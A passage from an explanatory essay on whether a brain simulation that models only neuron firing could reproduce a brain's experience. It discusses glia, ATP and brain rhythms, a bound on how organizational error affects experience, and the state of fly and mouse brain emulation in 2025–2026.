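- Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that can help change how a neuron responds within a second.

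Glia can also affect behaviour directly. Cao cites work on fruit flies in which astrocytes control startle responses. Even the neuron may be too large a unit, since single branches of a neuron can produce local spikes and release neurotransmitter while rarely affecting the main body of the cell. A model that records only whether each neuron is firing would leave out this activity.

McLean argues that each added detail requires others. A programmer who adds ATP has to model how it spreads, which depends on temperature and other conditions that then need modeling too. McLean also sees no reason for evolution to have separated software from hardware in the brain. Engineers separate them so that one program can run on many machines, but a mind never has to run on anything except its own brain.

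Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional copy in another material makes sense. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy works slightly differently. In his view, two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree, and small differences would build up as chips replaced neurons. This is a good objection to the claim that the chips change nothing, but it leaves open how much similarity experience requires.

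Godfrey-Smith's own proposal concerns brain rhythms, the slow electrical waves that electrodes on the scalp pick up. These waves extend across large parts of the brain and change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. They come partly from charged particles that flow across cell membranes without making the cells fire.

Fruit flies have such rhythms too. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at a different rate. A fly's brain activity reflects the flicker rate of the object it attends to, so the researchers could track its attention. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains, training them to associate the smaller object with reward. Afterwards the flies attended to the smaller object more often, and a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in their brains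 synchronized with its flicker.

This links the rhythm to attention but doesn't show that the rhythm has any effect. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, concedes that many neuroscientists regard brain rhythms as a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. He finds stronger evidence in a study of human memory, in which researchers changed a slow brain rhythm using an electrical device on the scalp. People did better when the rhythm synchronized more closely with the device. But the researchers measured memory, and a process can help memory without contributing to what anything feels like.

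If brain rhythms matter, a simulation might not need a special program for them. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if the rhythms arise from the low-level properties of neurons, a correct simulation of those properties will produce the rhythms too. A model that includes only the firing of neurons could miss the part of the rhythms that comes from smaller currents. That is a reason to choose level 5 over level 4, but not to simulate single molecules. Godfrey-Smith also objects that a computer would only calculate the rhythms and not have them, but this objection isn't about the level of detail.

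### Why neurons might be enough

The findings about ATP and glia show that many processes influence neurons, but not that the details of those processes matter to the mind. Readers of McLean's post replied that leaving out fluctuations in ATP might remove a source of error, and that the brain may have enough redundancy to work much the same without them. Running up a flight of stairs slightly changes your temperature and blood chemistry, which must affect countless events inside your neurons, yet your experience stays largely intact.

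The example shows that experience survives small changes in these processes, but not that it would survive without them. A slight drop in blood oxygen makes little difference to you, but you would soon lose consciousness without any oxygen.

A programmer could often model a chemical's effect without tracking its molecules. For adenosine, the model might need only one number for each part of the brain, which would rise slowly and make the neurons there harder to excite. McLean answers that with so many candidate processes, at least one probably can't be simplified this way. That may be true, but a coarse model could still include a few processes that need much more computation. McLean's conclusion requires that the whole simulation need more computing power than any computer on Earth has, and a list of possible influences can't establish that.

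The argument from evolution also has a weakness. Although an animal gains nothing from being able to run its mind on different hardware, it benefits greatly from being able to think while its cells age, warm up and replace their proteins, so natural selection should favour brains whose large-scale activity withstands small-scale disturbance. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who similarly compares biological functions to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape while the air in it swirls about. But Cao doubts that this stability will yield a mid-level description that other materials could also satisfy.

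Chalmers's reply about noise applies here too, since a coarse simulation need only do something the brain could have done. Godfrey-Smith objects that this works for a single operation but not over time, because neurons' own activity keeps changing them and they never respond twice in quite the same way. If the simulation gets those changes slightly wrong, its errors will compound. This is a serious problem if the copy must keep behaving like a particular person for years, but a smaller one for the claim that it is conscious, since a person who develops differently from you is no less conscious.

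McLean's practical claim is about whether a simulation would have the same experience as the original brain, so evidence that a coarse simulation would differ from the original counts against that claim. One reader pointed out that this evidence doesn't rule out the simulation having a different experience, and McLean accepts that this is a separate question.

On present evidence, a model of neurons' firing alone probably couldn't predict everything a brain does over hours or days, because chemicals such as adenosine alter the firing. But the evidence Cao and Godfrey-Smith cite doesn't show that a model would have to track individual molecules. The workshop's range of levels 4 to 6 is still a sensible guess at the detail needed to predict behaviour.

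### How much an error would matter

Any feasible simulation will differ slightly from the brain it models, so its experience might be slightly different, very different or absent. Kanai and Ma address this by extending their preservation theorem to machines that match a brain only approximately.

Let d_K be the distance between the organization of a brain B and that of a machine M, and let d_Q be the distance between their experiences. Kanai and Ma assume that there is a number L such that, for all the systems in question,

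d_Q(B, M) ≤ L × d_K(B, M)

It follows at once that if the error in organization is less than e, the difference in experience is less than L × e.

To see what this means, we can make up two scales. Let d_K be the share of all possible disturbances to which the simulated brain responds differently from the real one. Let d_Q run from 0, for no difference in experience, to 1, for the difference between being wide awake and having no experience at all. Suppose a simulation's error in organization is less than 0.01:

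| Value of L | Limit on the difference in experience | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 | The simulation's experience is very close to the brain's |
| 500 | 500 × 0.01 = 5 | Nothing, because the scale stops at 1 |

With L at 500, the builders would have to make the simulation 250 times more exact, reducing the error to 0.00004, to be sure of staying within 0.02. An inexact simulation might still feel the same when L is large, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

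There may be no value of L that is large enough, because experience might disappear at a sharp threshold. Two systems just on either side of it could then have almost identical organization but completely different experiences. Integrated information theory might allow such jumps. Under its exclusion rule, a tiny change could transfer consciousness from one set of units to another if the two sets overlapped and had nearly equal integrated information.

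Nobody can yet measure L, partly because we would need a way to put numbers on differences in experience. Psychologists can ask people how similar two colours look, but a simulated person would give the ratings its program produced, whether or not it saw any colours.

We would also need to know which features of the brain to include in d_K, which again means choosing a level of detail. Kanai and Ma say that if tiny physical differences can have large effects on experience, the measure has to include those differences. They leave the choice of level to future research.

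Even if researchers agreed on both scales, experiments could never show that L was small. Each comparison between two systems gives one ratio of d_Q to d_K, and L must be at least as large as the largest ratio for any pair. If researchers found a ratio of 3, they would know that L was 3 or more, but an untested pair might still have a ratio of 500. We can also compare only living brains with each other now, while this question requires comparing a brain with a computer.

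### Simulated brains in 2025 and 2026

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field. The table gives the size of four of the nervous systems it covers. The descriptions of the worm, fly and human simulations come from the post announcing the report, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | What simulations have achieved |
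|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About 6,200 | Models based on the wiring diagram, with simulated bodies, reproduce particular behaviours |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Whole-brain models reproduce known activity in some circuits |
| Adult mouse | About 70 million | Roughly 200 billion | A model of the whole cortex has run on a supercomputer |
| Adult human | About 86 billion | Up to 10^15 | Models approaching this size have run with simplified neurons |

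Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known fly model in 2024. They started from a wiring diagram that other researchers had traced in electron microscope images. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it has, and its predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. This is a simple level 4 model that leaves out the shapes of the neurons, the direct electrical links between them, glia and most of the chemicals that diffuse through the brain.

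Shiu's team checked the model against living flies. They switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar and recorded which others became active. They also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding movements, then used light to activate those neurons in real flies and watched whether the flies extended their mouthparts. Most of the predictions were right. This is good evidence that modeling neurons' firing and wiring is nearly enough to simulate a quick feeding response.

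But neurons in this model don't fire until something stimulates them, so it has no ongoing rhythms like those Grabowska's team recorded in real flies. The model does well on its tests and can predict feeding without these rhythms. If Godfrey-Smith is right that such rhythms are part of what makes an animal conscious, the model still lacks something essential to consciousness.

Envisioning's *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent (132)* reports that the company Eon Systems has connected a fly brain model of 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a simulated body, which then moved in several lifelike ways. Lifelike movement is a weaker test of the brain model than the feeding experiments. A well-designed body can walk convincingly in response to very simple commands, so the walking is little evidence that the model is accurate.

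The mouse cortex model is much larger and more detailed. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it divides each neuron into compartments, as in level 5. In November 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle announced that they had run it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model leaves out the rest of the brain, which contains most of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

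The wiring of the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku can't be an exact copy of any real mouse's, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers have reconstructed a functional wiring diagram for a portion of the visual cortex. The Fugaku run showed that a computer can run a model of this size and detail. To show that the simulated cortex behaves like a real one, researchers would need to compare it with recordings from a real cortex.

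Those recordings don't exist for a mouse or any other animal. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that the main obstacle to better models is a lack of data, not of hardware or algorithms, and that nobody has recorded the activity of a whole brain at single-neuron resolution.

Mapping is expensive too. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would add $7–21 billion.

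Smaller brains are more promising. Zanichelli and colleagues think it increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture all aspects of the brain in animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. With a recording of a whole fly brain, researchers could test whether a level 4 model, which includes only the neurons' firing, reproduces the rhythm that tracks the fly's attention. If the rhythm appeared only after they added the voltages across the neurons' membranes, level 4 would be too coarse to explain attention even in a fly.
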